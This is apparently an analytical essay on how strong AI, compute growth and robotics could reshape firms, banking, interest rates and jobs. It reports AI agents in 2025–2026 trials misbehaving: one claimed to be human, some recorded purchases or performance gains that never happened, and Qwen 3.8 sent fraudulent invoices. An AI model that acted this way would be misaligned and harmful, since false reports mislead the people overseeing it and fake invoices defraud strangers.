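A market with many firms may not be very competitive if they all use the same AI. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing programs learned to keep prices high without an agreement, and evidence that the same happened among German petrol stations after 2017. They add that a supplier could deliberately sell agents that are good at keeping prices high this way. Ten car makers that used one model to set prices might behave much like a monopoly.

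### How AI-run businesses did in 2025 and 2026

The best-known trial began when the startup Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for an AI agent called Claudius to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claudius into steep discounts. Claudius also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic then gave it better tools, including one for collecting payment before ordering goods, and added an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and the shop became profitable, though Seymour Cash's results were mixed.

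Larger businesses were harder for AI agents to run. Andon Labs gave another agent, Luna, $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Rent over the full lease comes to $270,000, so the shop can't survive on its starting money. Luna hired two people and later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that Luna had written the attendance policy, forgotten it, and needed a reminder to look it up.

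In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a similar lapse. About 25 journalists sent orders to an Andon Labs agent, which lost track of several, recorded purchases it had not made, and then bought everything the night before the deadline. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said such agents do well with one task but struggle with a hundred at once. He still guessed that AI could run a company like Walmart in about two years.

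False records are a particular problem for Patel's design. In *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), one agent reported a 40% improvement in an app's performance when nobody had worked on it. Anything an agent invented stayed in its memory as a fact. A central manager that absorbed everything its copies learned would also absorb whatever they made up, unless it could tell the difference.

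In late 2026, newer models did little better at starting businesses. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five online businesses, and all fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little, but it sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost $203 per business, mostly on advertising.

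About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, its five businesses would have taken in roughly $1,640 instead of $698, still slightly less than the $1,710 they spent. But few human founders make a profit in 77 hours. The trial shows that these models could set up a working shop, advertise it and find some customers. It was too short to show whether they could have built a lasting business.

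### Firms of copied people

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed picture of companies whose workers can be copied. These workers are brain emulations, or "ems". Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, because employers would choose to copy the most productive people. He expects a typical em to think roughly a thousand times as fast as a person.

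An em with a short job to do could copy itself, and the copy would start with all the background knowledge the job needed. The copy would then be switched off or retire to a slow, cheap existence. Companies would train a team once, copy it for many projects, and retire each copy of the team together. Managers would run faster than their staff, so one manager could deal with many subordinates without keeping them waiting.

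Copies could also make markets cheaper to use. A car maker that wanted to buy a secret battery design would have to see it to judge its value, but might then no longer need to pay for it. Hanson suggests sending a copy into a sealed computer to study the design. The copy would send out only a brief verdict and then be erased.

All these methods would work for any AI that companies can copy, pause and run at different speeds. Other parts of Hanson's picture apply only to emulations. Ems have human personalities, so they need rest, care about status and may resent a boss. They earn wages, which competition pushes down to about the cost of the hardware they run on. Hanson also assumes that nobody understands emulated brains well enough to merge two copies that have had different experiences. Em companies therefore still need meetings and reports, and most of what a short-lived copy learns disappears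 with it. Patel's firm keeps that knowledge because its central manager absorbs it.

### More compute: who owns the new machines

As AI takes over more of a company's work, the company spends less on wages and more on computing. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which the agents spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on everything else. Spending on computing goes to the owners of chips and data centres, but whether a sudden growth in compute makes them richer depends on where the growth happens.

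If every computer became a million times faster overnight, the owners of data centres might lose business. A laptop that now performs 10^13 operations a second would perform 10^19, about as many as the cluster in the earlier example, which could run 11,600 copies of an AI. Small companies could then do on their own computers what they now pay a data centre to do. But if the growth came from a few companies building better data centres, everyone else would have to rent from them.

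Chip owners would gain only if demand grew faster than prices fell. If capacity rises a hundredfold and the price of a calculation falls to a fiftieth, total revenue doubles. If the price falls to a two-hundredth, revenue halves. Shahidi and colleagues expect competition to keep AI agents cheap, because copying them costs almost nothing. They see an exception where an agent does better with more compute. In a lawsuit or a large negotiation, each side would want to outspend the other, and chip owners would earn money from both.

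Vastly more compute without strong AI would let a car maker simulate thousands of crashes before building a prototype, and model airflow and batteries better. This would save money, but its rivals could rent the same compute, so most of the savings would probably go to customers. In self-driving software, though, a rival with both driving data and its own chips could train many more versions, and a car maker with neither might end up building only the vehicles for another company's software.

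### Robotics: factories, sites and permits

If robots could do all the physical work, the car maker's trained assembly workers would no longer give it an advantage. But it would still own factories with permits, power and nearby suppliers, and those factories would be extremely valuable at first. While physical goods were expensive, as they are early in Binder's model, the car maker might earn more by making robots than cars.

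Speed of construction would matter more than almost anything else. Suppose two companies can each double their robots and factories every year, but one waits two years longer for a permit. When it starts, its rival is already four times as large and will remain so for as long as both keep doubling. Companies would therefore pay a great deal for land already approved for heavy industry. They might also put more effort into obtaining permits, or delaying a rival's, than into designing better products.

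These high profits from factories should not last, because robots can build more factories, and competition would then reduce the profit on each one. Robots can't make more land or ore, and good sites for power stations are also limited, so their owners would receive a growing share of income. Mining companies and landowners could earn more from an industrial explosion than the car maker that helped start it.

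Robotics could also change what the car maker buys from others. A supplier that builds a plant for one customer risks that customer demanding a lower price once the plant is finished. Economists call this a hold-up, and it gives the two companies a reason to merge. Their standard example is General Motors, which took full control of the body maker Fisher Body in 1926, although Coase disputed that a hold-up was the reason. A plant full of general-purpose robots could switch to another customer's product within days, so its owner would have less to fear. Mines and power lines can't move, so companies would still have good reason to own them.

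### Directors, liability and ownership

Company law in many places requires human directors. In Britain, every company must have at least one, and in Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, every director must be a natural person. That doesn't guarantee human control, since a director can approve whatever an AI recommends. *A brief history of the automated corporation*, a fictional history written as if in 2041, describes boards whose human members leave much or all of their work to AI systems.

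Some other kinds of company have looser rules. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up an American limited liability company, write an agreement that puts a program in charge, and then leave, so that the company has no human members. Many state laws dissolve a company that has no members for some months, and it is uncertain whether courts would let the agreement override those laws. The businesses in recent trials did not attempt this. Luna chose the staff for its shop, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

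At present, a company is usually held responsible for what its AI system does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Other cases could be harder to decide. In a trial by Bottleneck Labs, the model Qwen 3.8 was told to make as much money as possible and sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. If somebody had paid, the company could have argued that it never asked for fraud, and the victim could have replied that the instruction made fraud foreseeable.

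Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to settle who is responsible for what an AI agent does. Governments could require every agent to have a registered human or company that answers for all its actions. This would need new rules, because the law rarely holds people liable for things they could not foresee or prevent. Alternatively, an AI could become a legal person, like a corporation, with its own assets that a court could seize.

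The second option is open to abuse because an AI-run company would be cheap to replace. One could keep $10,000 in the bank, earn $50,000 a month from false invoices and pass that money to its owner. Its victims could recover only $10,000 from it, and the owner could start a copy the next day. The imagined history includes a grey market of small AI providers that work like this and go bankrupt whenever a customer is caught. Legally requiring AI-run companies to hold enough assets or insurance would help, and so would making the owner repay the money.

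As long as people own the shares, it is clear who owns a company's profits, but less clear who owns its inventions. American courts have ruled that a patent needs a human inventor and a copyright needs a human author, so a company in which AI did all the creative work might be unable to patent or copyright its designs. Trade secret law has no such rule and protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to hide, whether a person or a machine produced it.

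AI-run companies would have a strong reason to keep their discoveries secret, which would make the companies harder to regulate. Hadfield and Koh point out that a regulator can judge a car by testing the finished product, but judging an advanced AI system also requires access to its training data and methods. Car makers have long had to let inspectors test their cars, and a car maker run by AI might also have to let them examine the AI that manages it.

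## What each cause would do to banks and money

AI could run a bank much as it could run a car maker. But a bank can fail over a weekend, because it owes most of its money to customers who may ask for it back at any time. It has five main jobs:

- taking deposits, which customers can withdraw on demand
- lending for long periods, such as thirty years on a house
- judging which borrowers will repay
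- moving payments between accounts
- keeping secure records of who owns what

A simple example is a bank with $100 billion in assets. It has lent $90 billion as new 30-year mortgages at a fixed 5% and keeps $10 billion in reserve. Depositors supplied $92 billion, and shareholders supplied the other $8 billion, which is the bank's capital and absorbs losses first. The bank fails if it loses more than $8 billion, or if customers withdraw money faster than it can raise cash.

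Strong AI would probably first disrupt deposits and the way banks assess borrowers. Radical robotics would threaten long-term loans. Sudden compute growth would mainly endanger payments and records, though less directly than one might expect.

### Deposits that can leave within minutes

Many people keep savings in accounts that pay very little interest. Someone with $10,000 who could earn 2 percentage points more elsewhere gives up $200 a year, which may not seem worth an afternoon of forms. A personal AI agent with access to the account could move the money every night to whichever bank paid most.

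Suppose the example bank pays 1% on deposits, earns 3% on its reserves and spends $2.5 billion a year on staff, branches and computers, leaving a profit of about $1.4 billion. If agents forced it to pay 3% on deposits, it would lose almost $0.5 billion a year. It could respond by closing branches, charging fees or paying more to customers who agree to leave their money for a year.

A run would leave much less time to respond. The bank can pay out its $10 billion reserve at once, about 11% of deposits, but then it has to borrow or sell mortgages, perhaps at a loss. Depositors who expect others to leave therefore have good reason to leave first, even if the bank was sound before the run. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for another $100 billion the next. Many of them worked in the same industry and read the same messages. Agents built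 on the same model and following the same news could all decide to withdraw within minutes, even at night or on a weekend.

This is an inference from earlier runs. Agents might also make runs rarer. The US government insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so an agent could insure all of a company's $5 million by spreading it across twenty banks, and would then have no reason to join a run. Money that leaves one bank usually arrives at another, and a central bank can lend to the bank that lost it. But the central bank would have to lend at all hours and decide almost as fast as the agents. Delaying withdrawals might not help, because agents that expected a delay would withdraw money at the first hint of trouble.

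### Safe borrowers who lose their incomes

A bank's work is mostly handling information, so AI can take over more of it than of a car maker's work. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, starts from this idea. It examines four functions of finance: bringing savers and borrowers together, insurance, managing investments, and payments. A shorter version adds that better information processing has made finance more efficient but also brought more complex risks.

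An AI system assessing a small firm for a loan could read its invoices every day, whereas a loan officer might read its accounts once a year. But a lending model learns from past loans, and the records of those loans include no period when the pay of lawyers, accountants and programmers collapsed together. By the usual measures, these professionals are among a bank's safest borrowers.

In *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI*, Korinek (2025) told the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, how an AI take-off could turn into a debt crisis. In this scenario, office workers lose their jobs first, some companies suddenly lose revenue to others, and governments collect less tax. If interest rates surge at the same time, households, firms and governments may all default.

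Suppose half of the example bank's mortgages belong to office workers. If a fifth of those borrowers stop paying and the bank loses 40% of what they owe, it loses $3.6 billion, nearly half its capital. The loss could easily be larger, because many families would be selling houses at once. A government could prevent most of this by replacing the lost incomes, but it would have to find the money while its revenue from taxes on wages was shrinking.

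### Programs that sell at the same time

Korinek also predicted in the talk that the next crash might come from AI trading agents. In the 1980s, many American funds used "portfolio insurance", in which programs sold shares or share futures as prices fell. In October 1987 this selling contributed to a one-day fall of more than a fifth in share prices. More recent programs have caused flash crashes, in which prices collapse and recover within minutes. AI agents are faster than these programs, and it is harder to understand why they trade.

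The danger depends on how strongly the programs react to a fall. Suppose each 1% drop in price makes them sell enough to push the price down by another k%. The total fall is then 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k) per cent. With k at 0.5, a 1% drop becomes 2%, and with k at 0.9 it becomes 10%. If k reaches 1, prices keep falling until other buyers appear or the exchange stops trading. A thousand copies of one model could push k close to 1, but a thousand agents with different strategies might keep it low, because some would buy when others sold.

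Central banks may be at a disadvantage too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes monetary policy as partly a game, in which traders try to guess what the central bank will do and it tries to guess how they will respond. The central bank now knows more than traders do about the state of the economy, but AI traders might understand its aims and habits better than it understood theirs. They could then engineer a crisis that forced it to rescue them. A promise not to rescue anyone would not deter them, because they wouldn't believe it after American authorities protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, including those with deposits above the insurance limit.

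Brunnermeier recommends blunt, published rules instead of finely adjusted judgements, since an opponent who understands the system better will usually be better at making fine adjustments. But traders can plan around a published rule. If a central bank promised to support every bank with more than $100 billion in assets, smaller banks would hurry to merge. A simple rule with a wide margin, such as requiring every bank to hold much more capital, seems harder to exploit.

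### Encryption and the statement of 5 December

Faster computers alone would do little to weaken good encryption. A common kind of key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, and an attacker without a better method has to try the possibilities one at a time. A computer a million times faster could search keys only about 20 digits longer in the same time. The cluster in the earlier example, which runs 11,600 copies of an AI, would need about 930,000 years to try every 128-digit key, even if it became a million times faster and tested one key per operation.

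Banks also rely on public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and lets a customer's computer sign a payment order. It depends on problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding two large prime numbers from their product. An attacker would gain far more from a method that takes far fewer steps than from a faster computer. A large enough quantum computer could use such a method on some of these problems, and new mathematics might provide another.

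With such a shortcut, a thief could forge signatures or read confidential messages, including some the thief had recorded years earlier. Forgery is the worse problem for payments, because a bank could no longer tell a customer's order from a thief's.

AI has begun to find new mathematics of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

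On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings, and brought forward their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

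They did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They also did not mention banks, explain how much computing an attack would need, or report that anyone had broken into a real system. An outsider can't tell from the statement whether someone could use the weaknesses to forge a bank transfer. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies to suspend the research, and adds that they appear to be continuing.

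In a July comment that Willison (2026) posted, the cryptographer Matthew Green was optimistic about AI's skill at breaking codes. The world is already changing its encryption, so this is a very good time to test the replacements, unless AI breaks all of them.

That helps only the institutions that switch in time. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that current guidance gives banks until the end of 2031 for high-priority systems and the end of 2035 for everything else. The 2031 deadline is four and a half years after the AI companies' deadline. The Bank of England wants the most important firms to move sooner, but a bank can't switch alone, because card terminals and other banks must support the new methods too.

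Banks have some protections that do not depend on cryptography. Staff can telephone a customer before releasing a large payment, reverse a forged one, and compare the bank's records with offline copies. Relying on these checks would make payments slow and expensive, but a forged message would not necessarily change who owned the money.

### The debt that pays for data centres

More compute also creates risks for lenders, because companies borrow to build it. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. According to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, that is more than twice the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) puts the cloud companies' total exposure at more than $4 trillion, including commitments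 that do not appear as debt in their accounts, such as long leases and guarantees.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It becomes circular when, for example, a chipmaker guarantees the loan a customer takes out to buy its chips. The purchase looks like ordinary demand, but if the customer fails, the chipmaker has to repay the loan. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such arrangements make real demand hard to gauge.

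Sudden growth in compute could make these loans harder to repay. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, borrows $7 billion of that at 6%, and rents out the chips for $1.5 billion a year. Its interest is $420 million a year. If far better chips appear elsewhere and the rent on the old ones falls by 80%, the company earns $300 million a year, which doesn't cover the interest even before it pays for electricity. The lender would hold a bad loan because compute had become more abundant.

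Markets had a small test of this in November. World Journal reports that companies in the Nasdaq Composite share index lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week and later regained part of it, with little effect on other markets. The Bank of England judged British banks resilient and announced further measures to cut their capital requirements by 0.3 percentage points, which would free about £100 billion for lending. The timing is awkward because banks would need capital to absorb the losses if AI borrowers failed.

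### Why machines that build machines raise interest rates

Robots that build robots would need mines, factories and power stations, and the owners would compete for money to pay for them. Economists use r* for the natural rate of interest, the inflation-adjusted rate that balances saving and investment when the economy is at capacity. In a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, gave a formula for an economy in which machines do the work:

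r* = A − δ

Here A is the yearly output per unit of machine capital, and δ is depreciation, the share of the capital that wears out each year. For example, a machine might cost $100,000 and produce $45,000 worth of goods a year, after the cost of energy and materials. If it also loses $10,000 of its value to wear each year, A is 0.45, δ is 0.10 and r* is 35%, so nobody who could buy such a machine would lend money at 5%.

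Today, adding machines lowers the return on each one, because companies run short of people to operate them. If machines supply the labour as well, the millionth machine can earn as much as the first, so extra saving no longer pushes the return down. A central bank also could not hold its rate at 5% for long, because everyone would borrow at that rate to buy machines that earn 35%. Orders would exceed what factories could deliver, and prices would rise.

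Interest rates might rise before transformative AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy whose growth eventually reaches 30% a year, with interest rates settling at about 35%. In the model, each household's share of future AI labour depends on its wealth when the AI arrives. Households therefore compete to own capital instead of lending, and one-year rates reach 10 to 16% while the economy is still growing normally. Without this competition, one-year rates would be about 3%.

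All these returns are measured in machine-made goods, whose prices Korinek expects to keep falling. Suppose $100 worth of machines becomes $130 worth at last year's prices, but those prices have fallen by 20% relative to land, personal care and other things machines can't supply. The owner can then buy only 4% more land or care. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that "economic growth" isn't one thing. Dollar interest rates would depend on which prices the central bank kept steady. In this example, the dollar return would be 30% if it stabilised the price of machine-made goods, but only 4% if it stabilised the price of land and care.

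### What happens to a 5% mortgage

If dollar rates did rise that far, long fixed-rate loans would lose most of their value. A new $300,000 mortgage over 30 years at 5% pays the bank about $19,500 a year. An investor who can earn 10% elsewhere will pay $184,000 for those payments, and one who can earn 30% will pay $65,000. The table also shows the borrower's yearly payment on a new loan of the same size at the market rate.

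| Market interest rate | Value of the old 5% mortgage | Yearly payment on a new $300,000 mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $300,000 | $19,500 |
| 6% | $269,000 | $21,800 |
| 10% | $184,000 | $31,800 |
| 30% | $65,000 | $90,000 |

The borrower gains what the bank loses. At a 30% rate, a borrower with $65,000 in savings could invest the money and pay nearly every instalment from the interest.

Even a rise in interest rates to 6% would reduce the value of the example bank's $90 billion of mortgages to about $80.6 billion, a loss of $9.4 billion, which is more than its capital. Accounting rules often let a bank ignore such a loss while it intends to keep the loans. But it still has to pay depositors the new market rate, and if AI agents move the deposits elsewhere, it has to sell the mortgages at the new price. Strong AI and robotics would therefore be more dangerous to a bank together than either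 would be alone.

Most real banks are less exposed than this one because they hold older mortgages with fewer years left, make shorter loans, and buy contracts that pay out when rates rise. Many also lend at rates that change every few years, which moves the risk to the borrower. Milliken and Seers report that the Bank of England expects 6.5 million British households to pay more for their mortgages by late 2029, typically by about £100 a month. That increase comes from a fairly ordinary rise in rates. If a household had to refinance a $300,000 mortgage at 30%, it would owe $90,000 a year in interest, and most such households would default unless their incomes had grown enormously.

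Governments would face a similar timing problem. If a state's debt equals its yearly output, each percentage point added to its interest rate means paying an extra 1% of output a year once the whole debt has been refinanced. The state can easily afford this while output is growing by 30% a year, but it may not be able to if investors expect that growth and rates rise several years before it arrives.

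### Saving out of fear

Korinek's talk at the Bank of England also covered precautionary saving, which lowers r*. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, and if they spend less, companies have less reason to invest in ordinary shops and factories. The strength of this effect depends on household finances, because a family that already spends everything it earns can't save much, however worried it is.

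If 50 million office workers each saved another $6,000 a year, they would supply $300 billion, roughly what the hyperscalers planned to raise from bonds in 2026. Strong AI will probably arrive before capable robots, so saving out of fear could hold interest rates down for a while before demand for capital surges. But borrowing for data centres is already pushing rates up, so this order is far from certain.

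A central bank could respond to lost jobs by cutting interest rates, but Korinek calls this a blunt instrument. Lower rates make borrowing cheaper for everyone, including companies building data centres, and do little for a dismissed accountant with no income to borrow against. A government can send the accountant money directly. Korinek would therefore rely mainly on taxes and public spending to deal with such disruption, while the central bank manages the economy as a whole.

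### Whether bond markets expect any of this

Investors who expected a singularity should already be demanding higher interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, base this prediction on how people divide their spending between the present and the future. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and someone who expects to be dead has none. A simple version of the relationship is

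real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption + yearly chance of extinction

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ at 1, expected growth of 30% a year adds 30 percentage points to the rate. Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to shares as evidence because the effect on shares is ambiguous. Fast growth raises future profits, but high interest rates make those profits worth less today.

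Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, and with forecasters' surveys from 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to come before higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But all these economies grew at ordinary speeds, and many of the periods overlap, so the data give limited support for a prediction about 30% growth. In an earlier version of the argument, they noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

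Rates have risen since. The real yield on 10-year US government bonds has averaged 1.9% since 2023, up from 0.4% in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, according to Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni Says AI Buildout Is Adding To Inflation Pressure*. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's widely followed estimate of r* rose from 1.36% in early 2025 to 1.65% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026). Analysts attribute the rise to investment in AI and to government borrowing. In *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026), an investment strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggests that investors may also expect AI to bring a productivity boom.

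These increases are far smaller than they would be if investors expected a singularity soon. Suppose investors thought there was a 50% chance that, within ten years, AI would either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that money no longer mattered. A bond that pays out in ten years would then have a 50% chance of being useless to them, so its price should halve, which would add about 7 percentage points to its yearly yield. Real yields have risen only 1.5 points since the 2010s, and AI can explain only part of that. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that weaker housing investment is for now offsetting the pressure from data centres.

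*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined how bond yields moved when companies released new AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. If investors reason as the theory assumes, the releases made them expect either slower growth or a smaller chance of either extinction or unlimited wealth.

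Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the test with 47 releases, including many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around releases of open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. The two kinds of AI are similar, so they seem unlikely to have opposite effects on the chance of a singularity. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains differently, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

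The first result also seems too large. Björkegren calculates that it implies the releases Andrews and Farboodi studied together lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited wealth by 3 percentage points. That estimate must then have started at 3% or more, which is hard to reconcile with a real yield of only about 1.9%. So bond markets provide little evidence that investors expect a singularity, and even less about whether one will happen, because investors may be wrong.

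### What banks and central banks would still do

Thirty-year fixed-rate mortgages would probably become rare if interest rates could rise to 10% or 30%. Lenders might offer floating rates, or take a share of the house's future value instead of interest. AI would do most of the work of assessing borrowers, but banks would still need capital to absorb the losses when it judged badly.

People would also still want a safe place to keep their money without needing an agent to monitor the news constantly. One option is a bank that keeps all its deposits at the central bank and lends nothing. It could repay every customer at once, so nobody would have a reason to rush to withdraw. Loans would then have to come from investors who agreed to wait to be repaid, which would make borrowing more expensive.

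AI agents might not use bank deposits for all their payments. Korinek told the European Systemic Risk Board that API credits, which are prepaid rights to use an AI model, were emerging as a parallel system. In mid-2025 this market was worth about $10 billion a quarter, six times as much as a year before, and the credits were fully backed by dollars. But credits are a poor way to save because the price of AI work falls so fast. If a million words of output cost $10 this year and $1 next year, a right to a million words loses nine-tenths of its value. A company could instead promise a fixed dollar value and lend out the money behind it, but it would then be a bank, with the same risk of a run and, at present, no deposit insurance.

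Central banks would still have to provide money with a stable value and lend to sound banks in a panic. They would have less freedom over interest rates, because the neutral interest rate (r*) would depend mainly on what machines could earn. Choosing which prices to keep steady would matter more, because it could determine whether a 5% mortgage kept or lost most of its value.

Brunnermeier argues that banks and central banks exist largely to make trust possible. Most people do not understand the financial system, but they can rely on institutions run by people who do. If AI alone understood the system, a supervisor who approved a bank's accounts would be passing on a machine's judgement without being able to check it. Simpler banks, with more capital and fewer kinds of loan, would be less efficient, but people could still inspect them.

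## What each cause would do to work and to power among states

Strong AI would first threaten the incomes of lawyers, accountants, programmers and other office workers, while capable robots would first threaten those of welders, drivers and builders. Korinek expects AI to reduce the value of office work, and robots that build robots to reduce the value of physical work soon afterwards.

### Who loses first

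The earlier bottleneck example shows how much it matters whether AI or robots come first. Suppose 60 office workers do a project's thinking, 40 manual workers do its physical work, each earns $50,000, and there are no other costs. If AI comes first and supplies unlimited free thinking, output rises to 2.5 times its old level. The 40 manual workers receive all the income, $312,500 each, and the office workers earn nothing until they move to manual work. If unlimited free robots come first, output rises to 1.67 times its old level. The 60 office workers then earn about $139,000 each, and the manual workers earn nothing until they retrain.

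Real gains would be much smaller, because the machines' owners would take a share and manual workers need tools. If 100 people shared equipment meant for 40, and equipment had a weight of one third in production, each would earn about 26% less than with a full set of tools.

Changing jobs would probably be harder if robots came first than if strong AI did. An accountant displaced by AI might become a useful builder's assistant within weeks, with an AI giving instructions, but a lorry driver displaced by robots would need years of study to become an engineer. Trammell and Korinek note that displaced workers' pay can recover in the long run only if they can learn skills that have become more valuable.

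### Jobs and pay in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence that AI is already affecting office jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month until June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since November 2022 had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Companies mostly hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing more, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

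Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, even counting those who wanted a job but were not looking. Both studies could be right, because a graduate who takes a hospital job after failing to find one in programming is still employed.

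European evidence is mixed too. Wiener Zeitung's *Arbeitsmarkt wird für Berufseinsteiger:innen immer härter* reports that employment in the EU's most exposed occupations was 5.2% higher at the end of 2024 than before ChatGPT, although companies were hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI could automate. In Britain, FE News' *Graduate Job Prospects Shaped more by the Economy and Public Sector Funding* (2026) reports that unemployment 15 months after graduation rose from 6.2% to 6.8%, and attributes the rise more to the weak economy than to AI.

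Studies disagree about AI's effect on pay. Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers’ Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026) describes a study by the investment firm Apollo, which found that inflation-adjusted pay grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others. Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, so a few unusual ones could have produced the result. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* reports the opposite finding from the job site Indeed, which looked at advertised pay. Exposed jobs had gained a premium of 5.7% since ChatGPT's release, or 2.4% after Indeed compared similar job titles and adjusted for seniority. Office work has therefore not clearly become cheaper yet, though it has become harder to get into.

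Business Today also reports that American employers cited AI for 116,175 announced job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, about 22% of the total. This is weak evidence, because a company cutting costs may prefer to say it is adopting AI.

Manual workers have done better in some trades, mainly because companies are building data centres. These projects pay about 32% more than other construction work, according to Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*. In November 2026, American factories added 13,000 jobs and construction firms added 8,000, while total employment fell by 6,000. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) attributes the blue-collar hiring to investment in AI. So growth in compute is raising demand for electricians before strong AI or capable robots have arrived. Much of that demand will disappear if companies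 stop building data centres.

Other forces also favour manual workers. Retirements and immigration restrictions have reduced the number of people looking for work. Cleveland Fed researchers quoted in Conversable Economist's *are the entry level jobs drying up for young adults* (2025) found that graduates' advantage in finding jobs had been narrowing since long before the pandemic. Americans without degrees have their lowest unemployment in decades, but UnHerd (2026) points out that they still face a much worse job market than graduates.

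### When AI directs human hands

If strong AI comes first, many people may do physical work under its direction, as in the first of the three stages that Forethought describes.

Very little of this happens yet. Outlook India's *AI is Making Blue-collar Jobs Great Again* cites a Federal Reserve study which found that blue-collar workers used AI in about 4% of their hours and that it saved about 1% of their work. Palantir, which sells AI software, says that Panasonic Energy shortened a battery technician's apprenticeship from three years to three months. If other trades could do the same, newcomers would benefit, but veterans would lose much of the extra pay they now get for their experience.

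High pay could itself end the period. Suppose a robot costs $80,000 a year to own and does one person's work. An employer who pays a worker $50,000 has no reason to buy it, but one who pays $100,000 does. The cost of the robot therefore sets a ceiling on pay, and the ceiling falls as robots become cheaper. Trammell and Korinek show that employers would eventually switch to robots even if the robots never improved, because ordinary wage growth would make any machine that can do the job worth buying.

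Directed workers might also help train their replacements. Robot makers lack data on physical tasks, and a million workers wearing cameras would provide a lot of it. A union could reasonably demand payment for those recordings, or ask for a ban on using them to train robots.

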